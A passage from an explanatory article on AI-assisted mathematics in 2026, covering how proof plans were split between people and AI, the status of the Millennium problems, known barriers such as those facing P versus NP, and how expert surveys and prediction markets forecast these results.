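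None of these projects tested whether AI could find a plan. Buzzard said the Fermat formalization "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing" to the mathematics. In the model's terms, people had already raised the chance that the plan was sound to nearly 100%.

### Who supplied the plans in 2026?

The new results of 2026 are harder to interpret, because people and AI systems often shared the planning:

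| Result | Source of the plan | Who solved the remaining parts |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Largely Balaban's programme | OpenAI's model |
| Kakeya conjecture | People had reduced it to local smoothing | OpenAI's model proved local smoothing |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied important parts of the plan | Mostly Claude |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI's agents, building on people's published methods and their own Euler result | OpenAI's agents |
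| Unit distance conjecture | OpenAI's model, using published number theory | OpenAI's model |
| Two thirds of zeta zeros on the line | Claude, combining published results | Claude |

People had already done much of the planning for Yang–Mills and Kakeya. The Kakeya result relied on local smoothing, which was known to imply Kakeya, just as modularity was known to imply Fermat's Last Theorem before it was proved. But local smoothing was itself a major open conjecture, so the model still needed its own plan for proving it.

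The unit distance and zeta results are better evidence that AI systems can find plans. Anthropic states in the zeta paper, which lists Claude as its author, that "the argument and its verification are the author's". Both arguments mainly combined published ideas, and once a system had thought of the right combination, it could complete the remaining parts.

The plan behind OpenAI's result on the Euler equations without an outside force may be the most impressive, because the result settled a famous question and, by OpenAI's account, people gave the agents no mathematical approach. But OpenAI's staff chose the problem as an easier one related to Navier–Stokes, and then built on the solution. Solving a simpler problem first is an old way of breaking up a hard one, so people did that part of the planning.

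A developer can also use extra agents to try more plans, as well as to work on more parts. In the main Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI's staff had groups of agents try different approaches, then shared the best ideas among them. "Our role was like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups," OpenAI's Dan Roberts said, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Sharing ideas makes the plans less independent, but it lets one group use a part that another has already solved.

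The run used more than 20 times as many output tokens as the Fermat formalization. The problems and models were different, so the comparison is only weak evidence that finding a plan accounts for the difference.

### Does splitting only move the difficulty?

Splitting a problem doesn't necessarily make it easier. To prove a theorem *T*, you can choose another statement *A*, prove *A*, and prove that *A* implies *T*. If *A* is trivial, proving the implication is as hard as the original problem, and if *A* is almost the same as *T*, proving *A* is just as hard. A useful split needs an *A* that makes both parts easier than the original problem, and finding one may be as hard as proving *T* directly.

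AlphaProof Nexus often failed by leaving a lemma unproved that merely restated the problem. In these cases the system had split the problem into several parts and solved most of them, but had made almost no progress on the problem itself.

Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture, a question in computer science that had been open for about 30 years, is a successful split that also supports the argument. Earlier work had reduced the conjecture to a claim about an *n*-dimensional cube: if you choose more than half the corners, some chosen corner must have at least √*n* chosen neighbours. Chen and colleagues use this proof to show how Prove2Me divides a theorem. It has three main parts:

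- If you label the cube's edges 1 or −1 in a particular pattern, half of the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are √*n* and the other half are −√*n*.
- If you then delete fewer than half of the corners, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √*n*, by a classical theorem of Cauchy.
- The largest eigenvalue can't exceed the largest number of neighbours that any remaining corner has.

Together these steps give the result, and a good student could prove each one. Nearly all the difficulty was in thinking of the pattern of signs. Before 2019, a system that could solve any sub-problem it was given but couldn't invent such a pattern would not have helped.

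Someone still has to find the hardest idea, but the argument leaves out the total amount of work. In the 20-part example, checking each part separately reduces the average number of attempts from billions at the whole problem to 67 at single parts, although no part gets easier. Perelman and Wiles each spent years on what remained after somebody else had found a plan. A system that could have done that work in weeks would have saved each of them years, even if it had contributed nothing to the plans.

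Splitting a problem can also reduce the work needed to find out that a plan is bad. If one part turns out to be false, nobody needs to finish the others. On the ninth day of the Fermat run, agents found that a statement was false as written, corrected it, and less than three hours later had proved the whole branch that depended on it. A system that can reject bad plans quickly can try many more plans, so splitting helps with planning as well as with solving the parts. Anthropic says that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to check whether it is on the right track when it works on new results.

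A reduction can also bring new people to a problem. Wiles had loved Fermat's problem since childhood but had put it aside for his career. Ribet's theorem turned it into a question about elliptic curves, which were Wiles's speciality. An AI system trained on many fields may depend less on this kind of reduction, since it already has some knowledge of both fields.

It is much less certain whether planning remains mostly a human contribution. In March 2026, Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, as Understanding AI reports. Alpöge says he first suggested such a connection, and Claude then found much of what was needed to make it work. An expert's starting point may have helped more than many thousands of extra tries. But earlier the same year, AI systems had found the decisive connection themselves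 for the unit distance problem, where the expert who tried number fields had given up.

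## The problems that are still open

At the start of December 2026, nobody had announced a full solution to P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture or the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Yang–Mills theory was only partly settled. Several older questions about whole numbers and most of the hardest Erdős problems were also open. In physics, a proof can't settle some of the best-known problems.

### The seven Millennium problems in early December 2026

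| Problem | What people or AI systems have proved | Who has checked it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | All of it (Perelman, 2002–2003) | Three teams of mathematicians, over several years | Nothing |
| Riemann hypothesis | All of it (Alpöge with Claude, 20 November 2026) | Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative jointly, and separately Rubinstein and Sutherland | Refereed publication, and an explanation that people can follow |
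| Navier–Stokes | A fluid can blow up under a smooth outside force (OpenAI, 8 September 2026) | Lean. A Cambridge-led group accepts the code but found mismatches with the paper | Refereeing of the paper. Blowup without a force is an unconfirmed claim |
| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | At least one theory exists that passes the reviewers' tests (OpenAI, 26 October 2026) | Lean, and five physicists | The mass gap, and whether the theory is unique |
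| P versus NP | Neither answer | | Everything |
| Hodge conjecture | Some special cases, with another claimed in October 2026 | Experts have checked the older cases, but there is no known independent confirmation of the new one | The general case |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | The part about rank for many curves, with a further partial result claimed in October 2026 | Experts have checked the older results, and the new one is under review | The general case |

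The online mathematics encyclopedia MathWorld's entry *Millennium Prize Problems* gives the Clay Institute's status and the mathematical status separately. Using the institute's list of 23 November, it counts the Riemann hypothesis as solved, Navier–Stokes as having a "proposed solution" and Yang–Mills as unsolved. But the institute labelled Riemann and Navier–Stokes "Active".

Caution about Navier–Stokes is reasonable because fewer outsiders have published checks of OpenAI's code than of Alpöge's. In its statement of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute said its prize rules are based on both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". A Lean certificate alone is therefore unlikely to win the prize money.

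### 2026 against the historical rate

If the half-life of an open problem is 100 years, the expected number of solutions in 2026 to the six problems still open at the end of 2025 was about 0.04. Companies and their employees claimed two full solutions and part of a third. Independent checkers have clearly confirmed the solution to the Riemann hypothesis, and the evidence for the Navier–Stokes claim is nearly as strong.

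| Half-life | Expected solutions in a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years (famous conjectures) | 0.04 | 4% | 0.07% |
| 30 years (Kourovka notebook) | 0.14 | 13% | 0.7% |

One solution would have made 2026 an unusual year, and the chance of two is about 1 in 1,400 at the rate at which famous conjectures are solved. These figures assume that the problems are solved independently of each other, which is doubtful when the same new tool can be applied to all of them at once.

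The record since 2000 looks much less strange. If both solutions stand, people and AI systems have solved three of the seven problems in under 27 years. With a half-life of 100 years, we would expect about 1.2 solutions in that time, and the chance of three or more would be roughly 10%. But two of the three came within 11 weeks, after 23 years with none, which is hard to explain with the old rate.

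Expecting AI systems to solve two of six problems in a year implies a half-life of under two years. Applying that figure to the four remaining problems would be a mistake, because AI systems probably solved the ones that were easiest for them first.

### P versus NP

Some problems have answers that are easy to check. For example, you can quickly check whether given values for the variables in a 3-SAT problem satisfy every condition. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, where "easy" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

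Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP. Proving it means ruling out every possible fast algorithm for NP-complete problems, including those nobody has thought of. Three theorems explain why familiar kinds of argument can't do this.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered what happens when every program can use an oracle, a device that answers a certain type of question in one step. They constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. Many standard arguments involve running programs without examining how they work. These arguments relativize, meaning that they remain valid whichever oracle the programs use. Such an argument can't prove that P and NP differ, because the same proof would apply with the oracle that makes them equal.

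**Natural proofs.** Another approach is to study circuits, which are fixed networks of simple logical operations. Researchers look for a property that most functions have but those with small circuits lack, then try to show that some NP problem has it. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that if the property is easy to test from a function's full table of values, the same test can distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from true randomness. Cryptographers believe that some generators withstand every such test. If they are right, researchers can't use an easily tested property to prove that an NP problem needs large circuits.

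**Algebrization.** Around 1990 researchers got past relativization on other questions by turning logic into algebra. They replaced "*a* and *b*" with *ab* and "not *a*" with 1 − *a*, so the variables could take values other than 0 and 1. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson let programs query an algebraic version of the oracle and showed that this technique isn't enough for P versus NP either.

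All three barriers still hold after the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Only the natural proofs barrier relies on an unproved hardness assumption, which is that some generators take about 2^(*n*^ε) steps to break, for some fixed ε above zero. The new 3-SAT algorithms are too slow to disprove that assumption.

The barriers restrict arguments, so they apply equally to AI systems and people, though they may affect the two differently in practice. A system trained on published proofs has learned mostly from arguments that the barriers cover, and running more copies of it won't help if they all try arguments of that kind. But the barriers don't rule out combinations of methods. In 2010 Ryan Williams avoided all three by using a faster algorithm for analysing one weak kind of circuit to prove a limit on what such circuits can do. His theorem is very far from P ≠ NP, because it concerns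 much harder problems than those in NP. It does show that the barriers can be avoided, and AI systems were at their best in 2026 when combining published techniques.

### The mass gap

Yang–Mills theory has a mass gap if a definite amount of energy separates its lowest energy level, empty space, from the next. Computer simulations on grids strongly support the existence of this gap and put the lightest particle of pure Yang–Mills theory at nearly twice the mass of a proton.

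Physicists usually calculate by adding corrections proportional to *g*², *g*⁴, *g*⁶ and so on, where *g* is the strength of the interaction. This method can't produce the mass gap, which should depend on *g* through a factor like e^(−*c*/*g*²) for some positive constant *c*. As *g* approaches zero, that factor shrinks faster than any power of *g*. With *c* = 1 and *g*² = 0.01, it is about 4 × 10^−44, whereas *g*²⁰ is 10^−20. Every coefficient in the factor's expansion in powers of *g* is zero, so the calculation gives a gap of zero however many corrections you include.

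In 1978 Konrad Osterwalder and Erhard Seiler proved that there is a gap in an artificial case, a coarse grid with a strong interaction. The real theory requires an ever finer grid, on which the interaction must become ever weaker. Balaban's method starts with a weak interaction on a fine grid and moves to larger distances, where the interaction is stronger. It stops working at about the distances where the gap should appear. Nobody has a method that covers the whole range from weak to strong interaction.

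Edward Witten, who told Mint that Balaban's work had left a path to the existence proof, believes no earlier work offers a similar path for the mass gap. "My guess is that it's pretty far off," he said, adding that he risked sounding foolish. His view is strong evidence about the state of the methods but weaker evidence about timing, since in March 2026 the Riemann hypothesis also seemed to need a new idea, and a proof came eight months later.

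### The Hodge conjecture

Polynomial equations in complex numbers define geometric shapes, some with many dimensions. Topologists describe the holes in a shape with objects called cohomology classes. Polynomials can also define smaller shapes inside the original one, and each of these gives a cohomology class. Every class that comes from a smaller shape passes a certain test. William Hodge conjectured that every class that passes the test is a combination of classes from these smaller shapes, with fractions as coefficients.

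A proof therefore has to show that enough smaller shapes exist, and there is no general method for finding them. In 1924, Solomon Lefschetz settled the case in which the smaller shapes have one dimension fewer than the large one. The conjecture allows fractions as coefficients, and Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch showed in 1961 that it is false if you allow only whole numbers.

OpenAI's October release includes a claimed proof for abelian varieties with complex multiplication, which are higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves with extra symmetry, The Next Web reported. If correct, the proof would be significant because James Milne showed in 1999 that this case implies the Tate conjecture, a similar statement in arithmetic where numbers wrap around at a prime, for all abelian varieties over finite fields. It would still not cover most shapes, since a typical shape is not an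 abelian variety and a typical abelian variety lacks the extra symmetry.

Bellal (2026) reports in *Riemann, Navier-Stokes, Yang-Mills…* that the new Hodge cases had not been formally verified and mentions that three papers were withdrawn after an error. These are probably the three that OpenAI withdrew on 7 October, but it is unclear whether the error affects the main claim. Peter Sarnak of Princeton said he would count the October result on the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem only once people had checked every detail, and by that standard the Hodge result isn't a theorem yet.

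### The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture

An elliptic curve can have infinitely many points whose coordinates are both fractions. Its rank is the number of independent starting points you need to generate all of them, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Around 1960 Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used an early computer to look for the rank in an indirect way. They counted the solutions of each equation in arithmetic that wraps round at a prime *p*, which gives a number *N*ₚ of roughly the same size as *p*. They then multiplied the ratios *N*ₚ/*p* for all primes up to *x*, and found that the product grew about as fast as

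(log *x*)^*r*,

where *r* is the rank. Curves with more rational points seem to have slightly more solutions at a typical prime. The modern conjecture says that the rank equals the multiplicity of the zero of the curve's *L*-function at the point 1. A fuller version also gives a formula for the function's leading term there.

In the 1980s Benedict Gross, Don Zagier and Victor Kolyvagin proved the part about rank whenever the multiplicity is zero or one. Manjul Bhargava, Christopher Skinner and Wei Zhang later showed that this covers more than 66% of curves in a natural ordering. For higher multiplicities, nobody has a general way to produce the rational points that the conjecture predicts. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis doesn't help directly, because it covers other *L*-functions.

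According to The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs*, OpenAI claims the full leading-term formula in its October release, but only for curves that meet specific conditions. Bellal describes these curves as a large family and says that the result is under review and that some specialists consider it only a technical improvement. Both accounts are second-hand, so it is hard to tell how much of the conjecture the paper covers.

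The search for curves of high rank shows more clearly what AI has and hasn't added to this subject. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the record rank was 29 until August 2026, when Alpöge and Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Searchers have since found thousands more at those ranks with AI's help. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part, estimates that he and others searched about 10^19 curves and found three of rank at least 32.

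Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. All the new curves came from a technique that Noam Elkies introduced in 2006, although Li has found several other surfaces that work as well as Elkies's original one. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, had half expected a new record every week from some unpublished method. None came, and he sees "not even a hint of such a method being known to anyone". A far larger search raised the record by three, roughly what you would expect from more work without a new idea.

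### Collatz, Goldbach and twin primes

The Collatz conjecture, from the 1930s, says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so you can combine that step with the halving that follows. Each step then multiplies the number by about 3/2 or by 1/2, roughly equally often. The geometric mean of these factors is √(3/4), or about 0.87, so the number should shrink on average.

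The Collatz conjecture is hard to prove because the average behavior of numbers doesn't guarantee how any individual number behaves. Tao proved in 2019 that almost all starting numbers eventually reach a very small value compared with where they started, but his result allows infinitely many exceptions. John Conway showed in 1972 that no program can answer every question of this general type, so a proof would have to use something special about the Collatz rule.

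Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Mathematicians have come close to both:

- Chen Jingrun proved in 1973 that every large enough even number is a prime plus a number with at most two prime factors.
- Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, and others soon reduced this to 246.

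The remaining distance is harder to cover than it looks. Sieve methods, which remove multiples of small primes and count what is left, can't by themselves distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from those with an even number. This limitation, called the parity problem, makes it hard to separate primes from products of two primes. Proving the generalised Riemann hypothesis doesn't remove it, so both conjectures stayed open after November 2026.

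### Failures that nobody published

OpenAI's September run on the Millennium problems is one of the few large failures on record. Although it solved Navier–Stokes, it left the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP and three others unsolved. It also covered a few other "high-impact problems" that OpenAI didn't name.

The run mostly showed what the model couldn't do in a few days, and its failures were a poor predictor of the next few weeks. OpenAI's models had a written existence proof for Yang–Mills theory on 9 September, four days after the run reached its Navier–Stokes proof, and Alpöge and Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

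Attempts on the Erdős problems are better documented. Of the 68 difficult conjectures that Thomas Bloom selected in August, 51 were still open at the end of October. Epoch AI published the budget, model and outcome of each of its own attempts, so readers know how hard it tried.

Most other open problems have no such record. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI released no data on which of the 4,000 problems behind its October release the model could not solve. Any of the thousands left over might need a new theory or might just have needed another hour of computing.

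The same uncertainty applies to famous problems that no company has mentioned. The fact that the Collatz conjecture is still open is weak evidence about AI unless someone has spent a serious budget trying to solve it. It would be strong evidence if, for example, three companies had each spent $10 million on the problem and not reported the failure. A count of open problems doesn't show which have been seriously attempted. Publishing the failures would also help people choose what to work on, since a problem that 10,000 agents failed to solve is a good place to try a new idea.

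### Physics problems that a proof can't settle

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found signs that a copper oxide loses all electrical resistance at about 35 degrees above absolute zero, well above the previous record of 23. Related materials now lose it at more than 130 degrees above absolute zero at normal pressure. In ordinary superconductors, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs, which then move without resistance. Electrons in the copper oxides also form pairs, but physicists still disagree about what binds them.

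Many physicists who work on superconductivity study the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the points of a grid and repel each other when two land on the same point. Each point has four possible states, so even a 6 × 6 grid has 4^36, or about 5 × 10^21, combinations. An AI system might well find a better way to calculate with this model, or even prove that it superconducts. Either result would be valuable, but physicists would still need measurements to learn whether electrons in a real crystal behave the same way. Real crystals contain impurities, and several kinds of order compete inside them, so experimental results often fit more than one explanation.

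Quantum gravity is harder to test in the laboratory. Its effects should become strong at around 10^19 billion electronvolts, nearly a million billion times the roughly 14,000 billion that the Large Hadron Collider reaches. Kevin Goldstein of the University of the Witwatersrand told Head Topics that the lack of experimental access is the biggest obstacle. He expects the world's best mathematicians and theoretical physicists to be machines within five years, but he thinks a unified theory is highly unlikely in the near future.

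Jonathan Shock of the University of Cape Town added that researchers haven't agreed on what anyone would have to prove. An AI system could show that a proposed theory is consistent, or that two proposals are equivalent, and either would be real progress. But several consistent theories could agree with every measurement made so far, and only new measurements could show which one is right.

### Are good problems running out?

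Tao has warned that mathematicians are using up good open problems faster than they are finding new ones. A computer can generate conjectures without limit, but a good problem teaches people something when they try to solve it, and recognising one usually takes years.

After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields Medallists made a related argument in an open letter, which more than 8,000 other mathematicians had signed by early October. Hindustan Times reports that the signatories objected to AI companies using open problems as benchmarks because this could shut down lines of inquiry before they produced new techniques or questions. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) similarly describes the Millennium problems as a focus for work across generations, which a problem can't remain for long if a machine solves it in 88 hours.

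Between the end of October 2025 and the start of September 2026, the number of solved problems in the Erdős catalogue rose by 145 while Bloom added 112 entries, so the number of open ones fell by 33. This fits Tao's warning only loosely, because some of the 145 already had published answers, and the 112 were old questions that Bloom had collected, since Erdős died in 1996.

Solutions also raise new questions. Disproving the unit distance conjecture left the true exponent unknown, and disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis reopened problems that computer scientists had considered closed. Whether these new problems are as good as the old ones will depend on what people learn from working on them, and AI systems may solve some of them before people have the chance to try.

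## What forecasters expected

Most people who forecast when AI would solve a Millennium problem chose the 2030s or later, but two solutions appeared in the autumn of 2026. A few expected one by 2028. Some forecasts that now look too late also included conditions, such as publication in a refereed journal, that no result from 2026 has met yet.

### Surveys of experts

In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports their forecasts for 39 tasks. One task requires an AI system to take a list of "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems" and "solve one without more input from humans". Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within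 a year if it chose to.

Each person considered only four tasks, so about 250 people answered this question. Each gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 27 years, or about 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks. Routinely proving new theorems good enough for top journals had the second-latest date, at 22 years.

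The exact year means little, because answers to such questions depend heavily on the format. The survey also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years reached 50% after 34 years, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities reached it after 17. Grace and colleagues combined the two formats for every question. The combined date for machines surpassing people at everything was 2047, three years before the date for solving one famous mathematics problem. The two dates could be consistent, since people might not have solved such a problem by 2047 either, but they suggest that respondents thought about the two questions differently.

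A 50% date of 2050 also implies some chance of an early solution. If the chance were the same every year, the total chance over the first three years, up to 2026, would be about 7%.

The question seems to have been new in 2023, so there are no earlier answers to compare. Answers to the older question about publishable theorems hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the forecast for the average task moved a year earlier. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, the month of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, so the answers were more than 18 months old by then. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the survey's 1,580 respondents moved the expected date for machines to surpass people at every task forward to 2042.

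A second survey used an easier condition. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave 60% by 2040. Bazir, in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, puts the panel's figure for 2030 at 20%. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of the experts gave 81% by 2040 and the least optimistic quarter gave 30%.

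The Riemann hypothesis meets this condition because Claude supplied essential steps and outsiders have checked the proof. A forecast about it can therefore be given a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score |
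|---|---|---|
| Median expert, by 2030 | 20% | 0.64 |
| Median expert, by 2040 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Most optimistic quarter, by 2040 | 81% | 0.04 |
| Least optimistic quarter, by 2040 | 30% | 0.49 |

One event can't show who forecasts well, because someone who expects every breakthrough to come early would have done best here and badly on many other questions.

### Prediction sites

Forecasters on Metaculus, who submit probabilities, and traders on Manifold, who bet play money, were right not to expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem immediately. In November 2024, 73 Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that AI would solve one before July 2025 (clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*). A similar Manifold market, *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, resolved to "no" that summer.

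Longer-range forecasts centred on the early 2030s. In July 2025, traders in the Manifold market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* put the chance at 31%. Prices that month in another Manifold market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, implied an average date of March 2034 and a 64% chance before 2035. In October, traders in a third, *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?*, put the chance at 84%.

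But in February 2026 Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* was at only 50%. A solution counted only if people contributed no new mathematical insight, and one trader argued that the chance was at most 5%. The strict condition may explain the lower probability, but the market had about 100 traders, so a few people could also have moved it.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) collects forecasts of when an AI system working independently will have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025 the median date was December 2033. It moved to August 2035 by August 2025 and to December 2035 by June 2026. The probability of a date before 2030 fell from 39% to 27% between January 2025 and June 2026. Forecasters grew slightly more pessimistic while AI systems improved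 a great deal, and the last estimate came after an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Only 14 to 18 people had answered, so the change could reflect one or two new forecasters, or old answers that nobody had updated.

Two other Metaculus questions help to separate doubts about AI from doubts about the problems. In November 2025, forecasters on isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020) gave a 38% chance that the next Millennium problem to be solved would be solved by AI. *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which allowed a solution by anyone, had closed at 58% by January 2025. If each unsolved problem had a half-life of 100 years, the chance of a solution in the three years to 2028 would have been about 12%. Many of the 182 forecasters may have answered years earlier, when more time remained, but as a group they were probably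 more optimistic than history alone would justify.

### Individual forecasts

The founders of Harmonic, the company behind the Aristotle system, made two of the best early forecasts. In a 2024 interview, they suggested that people and AI together might solve a Millennium problem by 2028 and the Riemann hypothesis by 2029, according to *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*. Both happened by those dates. The founders had a commercial reason to be optimistic and claimed only that this might happen, but few other forecasters named dates that early.

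In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alex Kontorovich (2023) gave no date but imagined AI producing "a million-line, dense, incomprehensible proof" of the Riemann hypothesis. He added in a footnote that another AI system might then explain it to people. The real proof was close to this in form, with 17 million lines, and AI has since written much of the explanation too.

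Hindustan Times reports that, until recently, some forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproved until 2035, and that Terence Tao suggested in October 2026 that people and AI might be able to prove it by 2050. The November proof is consistent with Tao's suggestion, since "by 2050" includes any earlier date. Still, Tao evidently didn't think a proof was imminent, and Alpöge also thought he had decades.

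The Pioneer quoted Noam Brown as saying that OpenAI "didn't expect it to solve any" of the six open Millennium problems. His remark is more informative because he worked at the company that ran the system, but it doesn't give a precise probability. Someone who gave each problem a 10% chance would have expected 0.6 solutions and could honestly have said the same.

Much depends on what each forecaster required:

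| Forecast | What had to happen | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023: 50% by about 2050 | AI can solve a famous problem without further human input | The Navier–Stokes run arguably qualifies, but people guided the agents |
| Expert panel, 2025: 20% by 2030 | AI solves or substantially assists | The Riemann hypothesis qualifies |
| Manifold, February 2026: 50% before 2035 | AI solves one with no new human insight | Navier–Stokes may qualify, and the Riemann hypothesis probably doesn't |
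| Metaculus, June 2026: 50% by December 2035 | Independent AI solution in a refereed journal | No refereed publication yet |
| Unnamed forecasters | The Riemann hypothesis stays open until 2035 | Wrong, by at least eight years |
| Tao, October 2026 | People and AI prove it by 2050 | Correct |
| Brown, on the September run | The system solves none of the six | Wrong about Navier–Stokes, right about the other five |

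*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people who refer to the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without an outside force, which OpenAI didn't solve. A forecaster whose entry said "Millennium problem" should accept the result, but one who meant the unforced version could reasonably object.

### Why so many forecasts were late

Reliance on history explains part of the error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer asked a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) about the expert panel's question, starting from the fact that people had solved one of the seven problems. If each problem has a half-life of 100 years, there is about a 19% chance that someone would solve at least one of the other six in the five years to the end of 2030. The median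 expert gave 20% for a solution involving AI, which is roughly what you would expect if AI didn't speed up the work and whoever solved the next problem happened to use it. The 60% for 2040 is somewhat above the historical figure of 46%, so the experts did expect AI to help, but mostly in the 2030s.

Forecasters outside the companies also judged AI by models that they could use or read about. In late August 2026, The Decoder wrote that the six Millennium problems were as far out of reach for AI as for people, partly because Astra had failed to solve them. Within days of that report, OpenAI began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes, and no outsider could have tested it. Surveys can also miss what insiders know. AI Impacts recruits people through their publications, and the leading companies now publish less. According to Portfolio, researchers at those companies are probably under-represented.

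Lack of access can't be the whole explanation, though, because Brown and Alpöge were surprised despite having access to unreleased models. Brown had told people in August that more computing power might bring the Millennium problems within reach, but he hadn't expected it to work so soon.

Benchmark scores were misleading too. The Decoder pointed out that AI had solved nothing in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's open problems. A table in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) shows that by the autumn AI had helped people solve one of six "major advance" problems and one of three "breakthrough" problems. More importantly, benchmarks mostly measure cheap attempts, so a forecaster also had to predict how much companies would spend on a single famous problem.

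For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians also based their forecasts on whether they could see a route to a proof. In August, Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* called the problem so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would never attempt it. This was a fair description of what people knew, but a poor basis for predicting what a system might find by trying approaches that seemed likely to fail.

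### Expecting too much

The opposite mistake is to treat a few famous successes as proof of a general ability. *Calabi-Yau at 50* is the clearest example. It claims that AI can solve the generic well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics "90% of the time", fully automatically. Its own table of Epoch's open problems lists ten of the 49 (20%) as solved. AI solved five of the 49 (10%) alone.

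The 90% seems to come from results on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult test questions whose authors already know the answers. Unlike these questions, an open problem may not have an answer that anybody could find. The 20% isn't a proper success rate, but it is far better evidence about unsolved problems than a test score is.

Epoch AI's interview with Daniel Litt is titled *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. "Jagged" describes the record so far well. In OpenAI's September run, the system that solved Navier–Stokes failed on five other problems, and thousands of less famous questions remained unanswered in its October release. A forecaster who looked only at the announcements would have expected the system to solve most of these problems.

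*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), a mathematician's essay, objects to a larger extrapolation, from proofs to the replacement of mathematicians. It argues that proving theorems isn't the main purpose of mathematics, which also seeks important truths and the connections between them. That is a reasonable objection to forecasts about the profession, but it doesn't bear on how many open problems AI will solve. On that question, *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who advised Alpöge's early research and won a Fields Medal in 2026, has repeatedly predicted that AI will become robustly superhuman at mathematics. The essay was written by an opponent of any use of AI in mathematics, so it isn't reporting his view to promote it.

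### Forecasts for the remaining problems

Extrapolation gives almost no guidance on the four Millennium problems that remain unsolved in whole or in part. If each has a 50% chance of being solved in any 100-year period, the chance that at least one is solved between 2027 and the end of 2030 is about 10%. If each instead has a one-in-three chance per year, the rate in 2026, when AI solved two of six, the figure is above 99%. Both figures rest on implausible assumptions, the first that AI changed nothing and the second that the remaining problems are no harder than the two that AI solved.

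Expert knowledge of the particular problem therefore matters more. Edward Witten guessed that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off", Mint reported, because there is no earlier programme to build on. Checking for such a programme would have worked well for the Yang–Mills, Navier–Stokes and Kakeya results of 2026, which all built on existing methods or plans. It works less well for the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody had known how to adapt Stepanov's method to whole numbers.

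By Witten's reasoning, the mass gap is less likely to be solved next than a problem with a half-finished plan. He named no year, so nobody can score the forecast exactly, but a checked proof within the next two or three years would clearly count against it.
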